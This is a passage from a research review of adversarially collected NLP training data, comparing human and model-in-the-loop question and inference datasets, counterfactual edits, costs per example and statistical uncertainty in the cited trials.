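All three detectors improved on the adversarial test. On the two outside benchmarks, scores rose by an average of about 1.4 points, but Sem-Detect got worse on both. These results, from a newer task and a machine adversary, were similar to those from crowdworkers, with large gains on adversarial tests and small or mixed ones elsewhere.

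Machine-written reviews largely avoid the mislabeled fooling examples that human adversaries produce, because an AI-generated review keeps its correct label however well it is disguised. The labels of reworded reviews are less certain, and Li and colleagues discarded those that changed the original judgment or barely changed the wording. The result is encouraging for tasks where the label depends on how the text was produced. In question answering and inference, a person still has to check whether each example's answer is right.

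## Controlled trials of other ways to obtain harder examples

Adversarial collection makes examples harder, weakens some annotation artifacts, and skews the data toward one particular model's mistakes, all at once. Another group of trials helps to separate these changes, because nearly all of them made examples harder or reduced artifacts without showing workers a model's predictions. The resulting datasets mostly did not beat ordinary ones on text from other sources, which suggests that harder examples or fewer artifacts are not enough to improve generalization. The clearest exception is in sentiment analysis.

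### Linguists in place of a model

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, looked for artifacts during data collection. They screened 155 crowdworkers, kept 121, and split them into three groups matched on the quality of their test answers. Each group wrote hypotheses for sentences from *Slate* magazine over five one-week rounds, producing 3,500 examples per round. The baseline group followed the ordinary MultiNLI procedure. For the second group, five linguists studied each round's data and added constraints to the next round. The third group had the same constraints plus a chat room where workers could ask the linguists questions.

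The constraints were banned words and optional challenges. After each round, the linguists picked five to seven new words that appeared unusually often with one label, and workers could no longer use those words for that label. Workers could also earn a bonus of 5 to 10 cents by meeting a challenge, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise or one that used only the premise's content words. For the premise "and she doesn't floss while driving", one worker met the first challenge with the neutral hypothesis "The woman has an automated car". Workers attempted a challenge on 28.6% of examples in the second group and 21.2% in the chat group.

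The constraints had the effect the linguists intended. A hypothesis-only classifier improved in all three groups as the data accumulated, but less in the two constrained groups. RoBERTa models trained on each group's data also scored about five points lower on the constrained groups' validated examples than on the baseline group's. Some of that gap may come from differences between the groups' writers, though. Before any constraints existed, a RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI scored 84% on the baseline group's first-round examples and 82% on the second group's. After five rounds, the figures were 87% and 82%.

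Results on HANS were mixed. HANS tests three shortcuts, and the overlap challenges targeted two of them, word overlap and the rule that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. Models trained on the constrained data did better on these two after the challenges appeared in round four, but the improvement was statistically significant only for a RoBERTa that had already trained on MultiNLI. On the third shortcut, that a premise entails any complete phrase inside it, the same model did worse with constrained data than with baseline data. The linguists had consulted HANS between rounds when they chose the constraints, so it was hardly an independent test. Still, 20 rounds of adversarial writing had produced no visible change in HANS scores, and telling workers which habit to avoid may be a more direct way to weaken it.

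Parrish and colleagues kept two test sets out of this process, the mismatched section of MultiNLI and *Adversarial NLI*. Training on any of the three groups' data gave about the same accuracy on each. The constrained data was harder and had fewer artifacts, but the improvement was limited to the weaknesses the linguists had picked, and each example cost at least 31% more, including the linguists' time.

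### Harder questions were no better for training

The largest increase in difficulty came from a randomized trial of multiple-choice reading questions. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned workers to four protocols and collected about 1,500 questions from each:

- Baseline workers simply wrote questions with four answer choices.
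- Justification workers also explained the reasoning behind each question.
- Expert workers took a tutorial and then wrote three practice rounds, which three experts graded for clarity, difficulty, creativity and the quality of the wrong answers. The workers got feedback, and only the best went on to the next round.
- Crowd workers followed nearly the same path, but other crowdworkers did most of the grading.

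Only a fifth of the writers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the Expert dataset reflects how writers were selected as well as how they were trained.

The researchers measured difficulty by comparing people with models trained on other datasets. The first two rows below cover only questions on which everyone checking the answers agreed. UnifiedQA is a model trained on 15 question-answering datasets.

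| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points by which people beat RoBERTa | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| Points by which people beat UnifiedQA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| RoBERTa's accuracy without seeing the question | 69.9 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 52.0 |

Expert feedback made answers harder to guess from the passage and options alone. It also roughly doubled the human-model gap for both models, but only when disputed questions were left out. Across all the questions that ten people had checked, RoBERTa's gap was 12.2 points for Expert and 8.7 for Baseline, while UnifiedQA's was 3.0 for Expert and 3.3 for Baseline. People disagreed more about the Expert questions, which lowers the human score too.

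A human-model gap measures how good a dataset is as a test, based on how far existing models fall short of people. It doesn't measure what a model would learn by training on the questions. Nangia and colleagues checked that separately by training RoBERTa on each dataset and testing it on the others. On the Justification questions, it scored 84.9 whether it was trained on Baseline or Expert data. On the Crowd questions, it scored 81.6 after training on Baseline data and 81.7 after training on Expert data. The researchers caution that the datasets may be too small to reveal a difference, and 1,500 questions is very few. Still, difficulty doubled without a measurable change in training value, which is a good reason not to treat one as evidence of the other.

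Answer options averaged 9.1 words in the Expert data and 3.7 in the Baseline data. The researchers suspect that the questions were hard more because of subtle options than because of complex reasoning. Practice in telling apart closely worded options might not help much with other questions.

### Fewer artifacts, no better transfer

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared five ways of writing NLI examples, with 8,500 training examples from each. The first was ordinary MultiNLI-style writing, and the second used a whole paragraph as the premise. The third and fourth gave annotators a sentence to edit, which was a copy of the premise in the third and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the fourth. In the fifth, each hypothesis had to fit one premise but not a similar second one, and the resulting examples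 were all entailments or contradictions.

Their main test was transfer to other tasks. They first trained a model on the NLI data, then trained copies of it on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark that includes yes/no questions, cause and effect, and word meanings. This tests whether training on NLI examples helps with other tasks, a looser kind of generalization than NLI on new text, so the table also gives RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI.

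| Protocol | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | MultiNLI | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI data | | | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary writing | 57.9 | 81.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph premises | 48.3 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrasting premises | | | 69.2 | 66.3 |

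Editing the premise removed most of the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier could exploit, but data from ordinary writing gave the best SuperGLUE results with both models. The only gain from a new protocol was 1.1 points on MultiNLI, when annotators edited a similar sentence. Nineteen professional annotators did the work, and many used several protocols in turn, so the comparison wasn't randomized. However, the order should have put ordinary writing at a disadvantage, because annotators had received more feedback by the time they reached the later tasks.

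With RoBERTa, much of ordinary writing's lead comes from one SuperGLUE task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa scored 76.9 on this task after training on data from ordinary writing and 65.4 to 68.3 with the other protocols, and few of the models in the study beat chance on it. Over the other seven tasks, ordinary writing still leads each alternative by 1.2 to 2.4 points. (The published averages are lower than the task scores imply, apparently because they divide eight scores by nine, but the order is unaffected.) XLNet's margins are smaller, between 0.4 and 1.4 points. It's fair to conclude that the new protocols didn't help, but less certain that they did much harm.

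Bowman and colleagues also tested a sample of the *Adversarial NLI* training data, which did slightly worse than an equal sample of MultiNLI, by 0.5 points with RoBERTa and 0.4 with XLNet. This is very weak evidence about adversarial data, because they drew the sample from a combined set of 1.1 million examples, only about 15% of them adversarial. Around half came from SNLI, whose use of image captions could explain the difference just as well.

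Another way to avoid writers' habits is to pair sentences automatically and pay workers only to label the pairs, as Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) did in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. Some pairs were similar sentences from news or Wikipedia. Others matched an English Wikipedia sentence with a machine translation of its counterpart in another language. The researchers gave every method the same budget for a given kind of text, $1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia. Each budget bought about 3,000 written examples or about twice as many paired ones.

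They call the results clearly negative for automatic pairing, but the NLI scores are mixed. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa reached 83.1% after training on examples written from news text and only 54.0% after training on those written from Wikipedia. The three paired datasets gave 79.5%, 64.7% and 50.9%. The choice of text evidently mattered at least as much as whether examples were written or paired. RoBERTa's results on five SuperGLUE tasks favor writing more clearly. Its average changed by +0.3 and −0.5 points with the written datasets and fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points with the paired ones. BERT's average rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points with all five datasets.

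Pairing weakened the link between "never" or "no" and contradiction, but it introduced a new artifact by linking word overlap to entailment. In the paired news data, word overlap between premise and hypothesis averaged 47% for entailments and 22% for contradictions, compared with 24% and 18% in the written news data. People also agreed less about the labels. The trial by Vania and colleagues therefore can't show the effect of training on clean data.

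### Editing an example until its label changes

Counterfactual editing is a more systematic way to reduce artifacts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to edit an existing example just enough to change its label. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. The text the worker leaves unchanged then appears with both labels, so it should no longer predict either.

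In NLI, workers edited the hypothesis, and separately the premise, toward each of the two other labels, expanding about 1,670 original pairs to 8,300 in all. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton compared this set with 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 44.0% on SNLI when trained on the edited set, down from 60.2%. On edited test pairs, BERT scored 67.1% after training on the edited set and 55.4% after training on ordinary pairs. On ordinary SNLI test pairs, it scored 73.5% after training on the edited set and 77.8% after training on ordinary pairs. Each dataset was best on its own kind of test, much as adversarial and standard data were in the question-answering trial, and there was no NLI test from another source.

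Sentiment analysis did have such tests, and the edits helped there. Workers edited positive film reviews to make them negative and negative ones to make them positive. BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, beat BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews by 5.1 points on Amazon product reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, training on the partly edited set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons, the best result for any method in this group.

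Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa for NLI on 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 original pairs and their edited versions, and separately on five different samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. On MultiNLI, the edited set did better than the 1,700 original pairs alone but no better than the ordinary samples. On a diagnostic set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the edited set did worse than the 1,700 original pairs. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, made a similar comparison on MultiNLI and found that RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data, while BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data.

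These results don't really contradict Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, whose NLI gains were on edited pairs and whose gains on outside text were in another task. Joshi and He offer a convincing account of why the NLI edits fell short. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "The two children are eating something" to "The two children are drinking something". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so a model learns to ignore it along with the real artifacts. The model will then do badly when the correct answer depends on "two" becoming "three". Joshi and He prove, for a simplified linear model, that editing too small a part of the meaningful content can make the model perform worse than no editing would.

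They also tested this on real edits, using 1,400 examples each time. RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new insertions when trained only on pairs where the worker had inserted words, and 74.9% when trained on ordinary SNLI data. On edits that added or removed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the one trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. A similar trade-off may explain why the linguists' constraints improved results on two HANS shortcuts and worsened them on the third.

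Edits can even strengthen an artifact. The easiest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is often to add "not" or "no", and hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited set than in the original pairs. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. Editing can therefore make a dataset much harder for a hypothesis-only classifier and still lead models trained on it to rely more on one particular shortcut.

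Sentiment may have turned out differently for several reasons, none of which has been tested directly. In the original film reviews, genre words like "horror" and "romantic" predict the reviewer's verdict, but they are of little use for classifying appliance reviews. Editing breaks that link because workers can reverse the verdict without changing the genre. Reviews are also long and can be reversed in many ways. When two workers edited the same review, both had changed only about a quarter of the positions that either had changed. The amount of data may matter too, because Joshi and He found that edited NLI data did better only below about 2,000 examples.

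Other studies also give edited data some support. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports better performance on outside data for tasks such as detecting sexism. In *CATfOOD* (2023), language models wrote counterfactual examples, and adding them to SQuAD improved RoBERTa's exact match on five of six outside question-answering sets, though the new examples supplemented the original data instead of replacing part of it. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser, more inventive machine edits made better training data for sentiment than minimal edits did, which fits the idea that narrow edits are the problem.

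*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) comes closest to adversarial collection. Workers edited yes/no questions and were asked to continue until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer, even if the answer was still correct. With 3,700 questions in each training set, edited questions were about as useful as independently written ones on two of three test sets. Edited questions had a clear advantage only if an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question. That cost ratio may be optimistic for NLI, where annotators in the five-protocol comparison took about as long to edit a sentence as to write one.

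### Do ordinary tests reward artifacts?

MultiNLI scores may understate the benefit of cleaner training data. MultiNLI's test examples contain the same artifacts as ordinary training data, so a model that has learned the shortcuts scores higher. In the study by Bowman and colleagues, a model that saw only the hypotheses got 52.2% of MultiNLI right when trained on ordinary writing, compared with 39.4% when trained on the edited-premise data. A model trained on data with fewer artifacts is therefore at a disadvantage on MultiNLI, and might reason better even if it only matches the other model's score.

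This can't be the whole explanation, because cleaner data also failed to improve results on test sets where the shortcuts shouldn't help. On a diagnostic set that experts wrote for the GLUE benchmark, models trained on ordinary writing scored 40.5 (on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect), while those trained on data from the three comparable new protocols scored 31.7 to 35.5. The linguists' constraints made no difference on *Adversarial NLI*, whose test examples had all fooled a model. Removing an artifact stops a model from relying on it, but what the model learns instead depends on what the examples contain.

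The edited NLI data was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in its 8,300 pairs, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. Joshi and He also varied the range of edits while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added more kinds of edit, and with all of them included, it was higher than when the model was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. This is the most encouraging NLI result in the group, and greater variety explains it better than greater difficulty or fewer artifacts.

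## Cost per example and statistical uncertainty

Nearly all the comparisons so far gave each method the same number of examples. The main exceptions are the text-adventure study by Yang and colleagues and the sentence-pairing trial by Vania and colleagues, which gave each method the same budget instead. Equal counts favor whichever method costs more per example. In the 2021 question-answering trial, a question that fooled BERT cost nearly five times as much as a standard one. The error bars in this literature are also too narrow, mostly because they ignore the variation that comes from which people happened to write the data.

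### What a fooling question cost in the 2021 trial

Kaushik and colleagues collected about 50,000 questions from each group and paid $0.75 for every five, or about $7,500 per group in base pay. The BERT group also earned about $2,040 in bonuses, at $0.15 for each of the 13,590 questions that fooled BERT and went into the datasets. The group's total pay comes to about $0.70 for each of those questions.

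| Questions kept | Number | Writers' pay | Pay per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All standard questions | 50,000 | $7,500 | $0.15 |
| All questions written against BERT | 50,000 | $9,540 | $0.19 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 13,590 | $9,540 | $0.70 |
| Only those that fooled ELECTRA | 17,468 | $10,120 | $0.58 |

These figures are approximate because the group sizes are round numbers and the researchers discarded all work by writers who failed validation. They didn't report how many questions that removed or whether those writers kept their pay. If some fooling questions were dropped when the researchers built the datasets, $0.70 is a little too high. The table also leaves out pilots, checking and fees. The whole project cost about $50,000, of which an estimated $27,000 or so went to writers. Spreading the other $23,000 evenly over all 150,000 questions brings the cost to $1.26 for a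 question that fooled BERT and $0.30 for a standard one, which is still a ratio above four.

The 11,330 fooling questions in the BERT training set cost about $7,950, enough to buy 53,000 standard questions. A comparison at equal spending should therefore use all 50,000 questions the standard group wrote, but the trial used less than a quarter of them. Kaushik and colleagues report no model trained on the full standard set.

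Increasing the number of original search queries from 11,300 to 23,100 raised RoBERTa's average on the 12 MRQA sets by 2.3 points and left BERT's unchanged. Going from 11,330 standard questions to 50,000 is a little over two doublings. If each doubling helped RoBERTa as much as it did with search queries, RoBERTa would gain nearly five more points, and the standard set's lead over the fooling set would grow from about six points to more than ten. This is a crude guess. Returns usually shrink as data grows, but the full standard set would also have covered thousands of extra passages.

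With equal numbers of training questions, the fooling set led by 8.5 points on the three earlier adversarial test sets. By the same extrapolation, a bit more than half of that gap would close, so fooling questions might still be better value for a team that cares mainly about adversarial questions.

Keeping every adversarial question lowers their cost to $0.19 each, only 27% more than standard questions, and $7,500 would buy about 39,000 of them. Discarding the questions that the model answered correctly accounts for most of the extra cost of adversarial data and most of the harm to performance on ordinary test sets.

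### Working time and stronger models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues paid $2.00 per task for up to five questions that beat the model, so each of these questions cost at least $0.40. If every task produced all five, the paper's success rates and average times imply the following.

| Model in the loop | Seconds per task | Successful attempts | Attempts for five wins | Seconds per attempt |
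|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 552 | 59.4% | 8.4 | 66 |
| BERT | 722 | 47.1% | 10.6 | 68 |
| RoBERTa | 686 | 44.0% | 11.4 | 60 |

Workers spent about a minute on each attempt against every model, but stronger models took longer to beat because more attempts failed. The fee stayed the same, so workers facing stronger models earned less per hour. Paying everyone the $13 an hour that workers earned against BiDAF would have raised the price of a question that beat BERT or RoBERTa to about $0.50. Including worker training and validation, the project cost about $27,000 for 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each.

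Practice can lower the cost per example by helping annotators fool the model more often. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), the researchers wrote the questions themselves. In sessions with one annotator, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero to 44%, 50% and then 61%. Sessions with two annotators started at 57% and stayed near 60%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a short project spends much of its budget while annotators are still learning.

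Costs are very different when the model is strong and the researchers keep every question, whether or not it fools the model. In *Models in the Loop*, the median adversarial question took 61.5 seconds and the median standard one 57.2, so 2,000 adversarial questions took about as long as 2,150 standard ones. Bonuses would have added little, since fewer than 2% of the adversarial questions fooled the model. Adversarial data led by 6.8 points on the MRQA sets, and another 150 standard questions would be very unlikely to close that gap. In this study, adversarial data is therefore also better at equal cost, if the lead is real.

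If the researchers had kept only validated fooling questions, each would have taken about 81 minutes of work, or roughly $20 at $15 an hour. A set of 2,000 would have taken 2,700 hours.

A fair comparison should also consider faster ways of writing standard questions. With an assistant that suggested likely questions, the median time for a standard question fell to 37.5 seconds. In the time it takes to write 2,000 adversarial questions, annotators could write about 3,280 assisted ones. Models trained on the assisted questions scored 5.2 points lower on the MRQA sets than models trained on the same number of adversarial questions, and nobody has tested whether 64% more assisted questions would close the gap.

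Worker pay can also be far less than the full cost of collecting an example. In the trial by Parrish and colleagues, the linguists' constraints raised workers' pay per example by only 4.1%. When the linguists' time is included at $40 an hour, the total cost per example was 31% higher than the baseline, and 59% higher with the chat room. Adversarial collection also requires hosting the model and, in the dynamic version, retraining it after each round. The pay calculations above exclude those costs.

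### Was the dynamic data worth twice the price?

Wallace and colleagues estimate that a verified example cost about twice as much in their dynamic NLI group as in the standard one, and they argue that the dynamic data was still better value. Their main result can't establish this because it compares the groups after 20 rounds each, when the dynamic group's verified data had cost about 1.8 times as much.

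The price of 20 standard rounds would have bought about 3,840 verified dynamic examples, or 11 rounds' worth. To compare the two at equal spending, the dynamic model's accuracy at round 11 should be set against the standard model's final accuracy of 79%.

The standard data led through round four, so the dynamic group had seven rounds left to overtake it. Learning curves often rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. If this one does, the dynamic model would need to have reached about 70% by round four to pass 79% by round 11 and finish at 84.4%. That seems likely for a model that could already do NLI before the first round, so the claim of better value is probably right for RoBERTa on these ten paragraphs.

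The margin is smaller for ALBERT. The same assumption requires about 78.5% by round four, because ALBERT's final score with standard data was much closer to its score with dynamic data. On HANS and MultiNLI, none of the new data made a visible difference, so collecting none was the cheapest option.

In a larger project, the money saved by using standard writers could also pay for examples about new passages, which the ten-paragraph design ruled out.

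### Training runs, test items and writers

If one model beats another by three points, part of that gap may come from the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and some of the initial weights. Part may also come from the particular questions in the test set, and part from the particular people who wrote the training data. Each source needs a different check, and most papers in this literature check only one or two.

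The standard deviations that Kaushik and colleagues report over ten runs measure only variation due to the random seed. That variation was large for BERT trained on fooling questions. On the trial's standard test questions, its exact-match score averaged 47.5 with a standard deviation of 10.0, compared with 68.6 and 0.5 after training on standard questions. The 47.5 average has a standard error of about 10/√10, or 3.2 points, so seed variation is very unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. But a researcher who trained BERT only once on each dataset could have found a gap anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points.

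RoBERTa was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the same test, but this steadiness can make a small gap look more certain than it is. On the fooling test, RoBERTa scored 1.2 points higher after training on fooling questions than after training on the random adversarial set. That gap is about six standard errors if only variation between seeds is counted. However, it amounts to about 14 of the 1,130 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions. More training runs would make the gap look even more certain, but they would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions or writers.

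For accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test items is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. For the dynamic model's 84.4% on 979 examples:

√(0.844 × 0.156 / 979) ≈ 0.012

That is about 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 82.1% to 86.7%.

Comparing two such intervals wastes information when both models answered the same items, since an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other. McNemar's test avoids this by counting only the items that exactly one model got right. If b is the number that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second got right, the test statistic is:

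(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two models were equally accurate, b and c should be about equal. A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose 100 of the dynamic model's roughly 153 mistakes were also among the standard model's 207. Then only the standard model was wrong on b = 107 examples and only the dynamic model on c = 53, which gives a statistic of about 18.

Both calculations treat the 979 examples as independent, but each paragraph has about 98 of them, and a model that misunderstands a paragraph may get several of its examples wrong. Even a correlation of 0.02 between examples on the same paragraph would raise the standard error of the 84.4% from 1.2 to about 2 percentage points. The 5.5-point gap would probably still be too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller gaps in the study might not be.

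### Twelve test sets and three models

Kaushik and colleagues tested three models on 12 MRQA sets, which makes 36 comparisons for any pair of training sets. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, about two of the 36 would be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one would be 84%. The trial also had two models in the loop and trained on the new data both with and without the original queries. This makes 144 comparisons, with about seven false positives expected under the same assumptions, before counting F1 separately or distinguishing the fooling sets from the random ones.

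This does not undermine the main finding, because BERT did significantly better with standard data on nine of the 12 sets, and chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result. But it is a good reason to ignore isolated gaps of about a point and to trust the average over all 12 sets more than the result on any one.

The 12 sets aren't independent evidence, though, because they all test models trained on the same few datasets. If the standard group happened to include unusually good writers, models trained on its data could do better on most of the sets at once, and no correction for multiple comparisons would account for that.

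### Would other writers have given the same result?

Parrish and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the effect of individual annotators. They sorted each group's data by annotator and trained ten models, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Every model had the same amount of training data but was missing a different few annotators, so the spread of the ten scores shows how much a result depends on particular annotators.

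The raw spread understates the uncertainty because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their examples. The jackknife, the usual correction for this design, multiplies the standard deviation of the ten scores by about 2.8. A standard deviation of 0.7 points would give a standard error of about 2 points. Part of that error would still come from seed variation, since each model is also a new training run.

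Parrish and colleagues had 30 to 37 annotators per group. The 2021 trial had 741 question writers, or about 250 per group, so its results should be less sensitive to individual writers. How much less depends on how evenly the writers shared the work. If 25 of 250 writers produced half the questions, the data would be about as varied as if 90 people had contributed equally.

The 2021 trial also includes a rough replication, in which a separate group of workers wrote questions meant to fool ELECTRA. The table gives RoBERTa's average exact match on the 12 MRQA sets in each comparison.

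| Model in the loop | Standard | Random adversarial | Fooling | Loss from standard to fooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 5.9 |
| ELECTRA | 45.6 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.3 |

The ranking is the same in both rows, but the loss is less than half as large with ELECTRA. Random seeds can't explain that difference, because they change a ten-run average over 12 test sets by only a few tenths of a point. The writers, the passages, the size of the training sets and the model in the loop all differ between the two rows, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The six-point loss from questions written to fool a model is best read as a loss of two to six points, and a different group of writers might produce a loss outside that range.

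Resampling the writers would give a better estimate. Researchers could draw writers at random with replacement, rebuild each training set from those writers' questions, retrain, and repeat perhaps 20 times. With models as small as RoBERTa, this now costs little compared with collecting the data.

### When a chatbot writes for the crowdworker

A team repeating one of the main question-answering or NLI trials today could no longer assume that people wrote the examples. That assumption was reasonable for the original trials, which all finished before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 reported seeing responses written by a language model.

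The 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers or texts. It could be too high because people who had run into the problem were more likely to take part, or too low because many cases go unnoticed. Researchers relied most on an AI-like style and unusually fast completion as signs, neither of which proves that a worker used a language model. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text and that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

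Random assignment makes the adversarial and standard groups about equally inclined to use a chatbot at the start, but the two tasks then give them different reasons to use one. A standard worker earns full pay for any acceptable question, so pasting in a chatbot's question is the fastest way to finish. An adversarial worker who does the same gets the base pay but may miss the bonus. That worker may therefore write by hand, or may ask the chatbot for trick questions and submit them until one fools the model. It isn't obvious which group would submit more machine-written text.

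Any such difference becomes part of the measured effect. A new trial might find that adversarial data generalizes better only because its writers did more of the writing themselves. The opposite error is also possible. Barring workers from joining more than one group, as Wallace and colleagues did, helps little if the same chatbot writes for all the groups.

Removing suspicious responses could introduce another imbalance. Workers writing adversarial examples often need several attempts, so a cut-off for suspiciously fast work would probably catch more chatbot users in the standard group. Of the 44 researchers who had seen machine-written responses, 25 excluded them and six kept them without special treatment.

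Chatbot use also reduces the number of independent writers. Suppose 250 workers contribute equally, but 85 of them paste in questions from the same chatbot. In the worst case, those 85 count as a single writer responsible for a third of the data, and the dataset is about as varied as one written by eight people. The loss would be smaller in practice because workers would prompt the chatbot differently and edit its output, but the number of workers is no longer a good measure of variety.

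Disabling copy and paste makes chatbots less convenient, but people can still retype the text. Some of the survey's respondents prefer small in-house groups whose work they can check. In this kind of trial, using small groups would replace the chatbot problem with another, because Geva and colleagues found that models depend most on individual writers' habits when the group is small.

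## How adversarially written examples differ from ordinary ones

Adversarial and ordinary examples differ most clearly in what people ask about and in how many examples are wrong. Workers trying to fool a model ask fewer questions about names and dates, and keeping only the questions that fool it raises the share with bad answers. Both differences could explain part of the loss on ordinary question-answering tests. Adversarial examples are also modestly longer and have somewhat weaker annotation artifacts, though some of these differences shrink after correcting for sentence length or label balance.

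### Fewer questions about names and dates

The 2021 trial is the best source on changes in question type because it randomly assigned writers to groups. Kaushik and colleagues counted question words in their validation sets, which contain 1,130 questions each in the BERT comparison and 1,456 each in the ELECTRA comparison.

| Share of questions | Standard | Random adversarial | Fooling |
|---|---|---|---|
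| BERT: "what" | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| BERT: "who" | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| BERT: "when" | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| ELECTRA: "what" | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| ELECTRA: about dates | 15% | 11% | 6% |

The likely reason is that both models were good at finding dates and names, and workers who noticed this stopped asking for them. The filter then removed many of the remaining date and name questions. About two-thirds of the random adversarial set had fooled BERT, so the counts imply that "when" questions made up about 4% of the questions that fooled BERT and about 18% of those that didn't.

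The fooling set therefore gives a model little training on some of the most ordinary questions people ask. This could explain part of the loss on trivia sets such as TriviaQA and SearchQA, where the answers tend to be names, but probably not all of it. The number of "who" and "when" questions falls from 368 in the standard set to 285 in the random adversarial set and 209 in the fooling set, so each step removes about the same number. But RoBERTa's average over the 11 MRQA sets other than DROP fell by 2.6 points at the first step and 4.7 at the second. Unless losing the second group of questions does much more harm than losing the first, the filter must also do harm in some other way.

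### Numerical reasoning and the gain on DROP

Kaushik and colleagues also sorted 100 questions from each set by type. In the BERT comparison, 7 of the standard questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in the random adversarial set and 11 in the fooling set. RoBERTa's score on DROP, which is heavy on numerical reasoning, was also lowest after training on the standard set and highest after training on the random adversarial set.

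The match is suggestive, but the samples are small. A gap as large as 18 against 7 would arise by chance only about 2% to 3% of the time, while a gap of 11 against 7 could easily be due to chance.

The ELECTRA groups show no such shift. Their samples contained 10 numerical questions in the standard set, 9 in the random adversarial set and 8 in the fooling set. Even so, RoBERTa scored about seven points higher on DROP after training on the random adversarial set than on the standard set, roughly half the gain in the BERT comparison. Extra numerical questions may account for the rest of the BERT gain, but part of the gain on DROP must have another source.

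Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions written against BiDAF were the best training data for DROP because they included more comparison questions, such as which of two teams scored more, than the other adversarial sets. They labeled 100 questions from each dataset and found that comparisons made up 60% of the questions from DROP, 11% of those written against BiDAF, 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa.

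Comparison questions can explain only the last few points of the F1 gain on DROP. Training RoBERTa on the BERT set, whose sample contained only one comparison question, raised its F1 by 13.2 points over training on SQuAD. Training on the BiDAF set raised it by 16.0 points.

### Less matching of words

More generally, workers copy less from the passage. In the samples that Bartolo and colleagues labeled, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions and 42% of Natural Questions, but only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 to 2.2 in the adversarial sets. Some of this may be due to the interface, which told workers to avoid words from the passage.

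Practice with paraphrase plausibly explains the gains on other adversarial tests, since a model that only looks for matching words will fail on most of them. The lack of literal questions doesn't explain the losses on ordinary tests well. The BiDAF set already had almost no literal questions, yet training on it lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD, where most questions are literal, by only 2.8 F1 points. A model that can handle a paraphrase can usually handle the original wording too. The larger losses came with stronger adversaries, so their explanation must depend on the adversary's strength.

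### Reasoning types in three rounds of inference data

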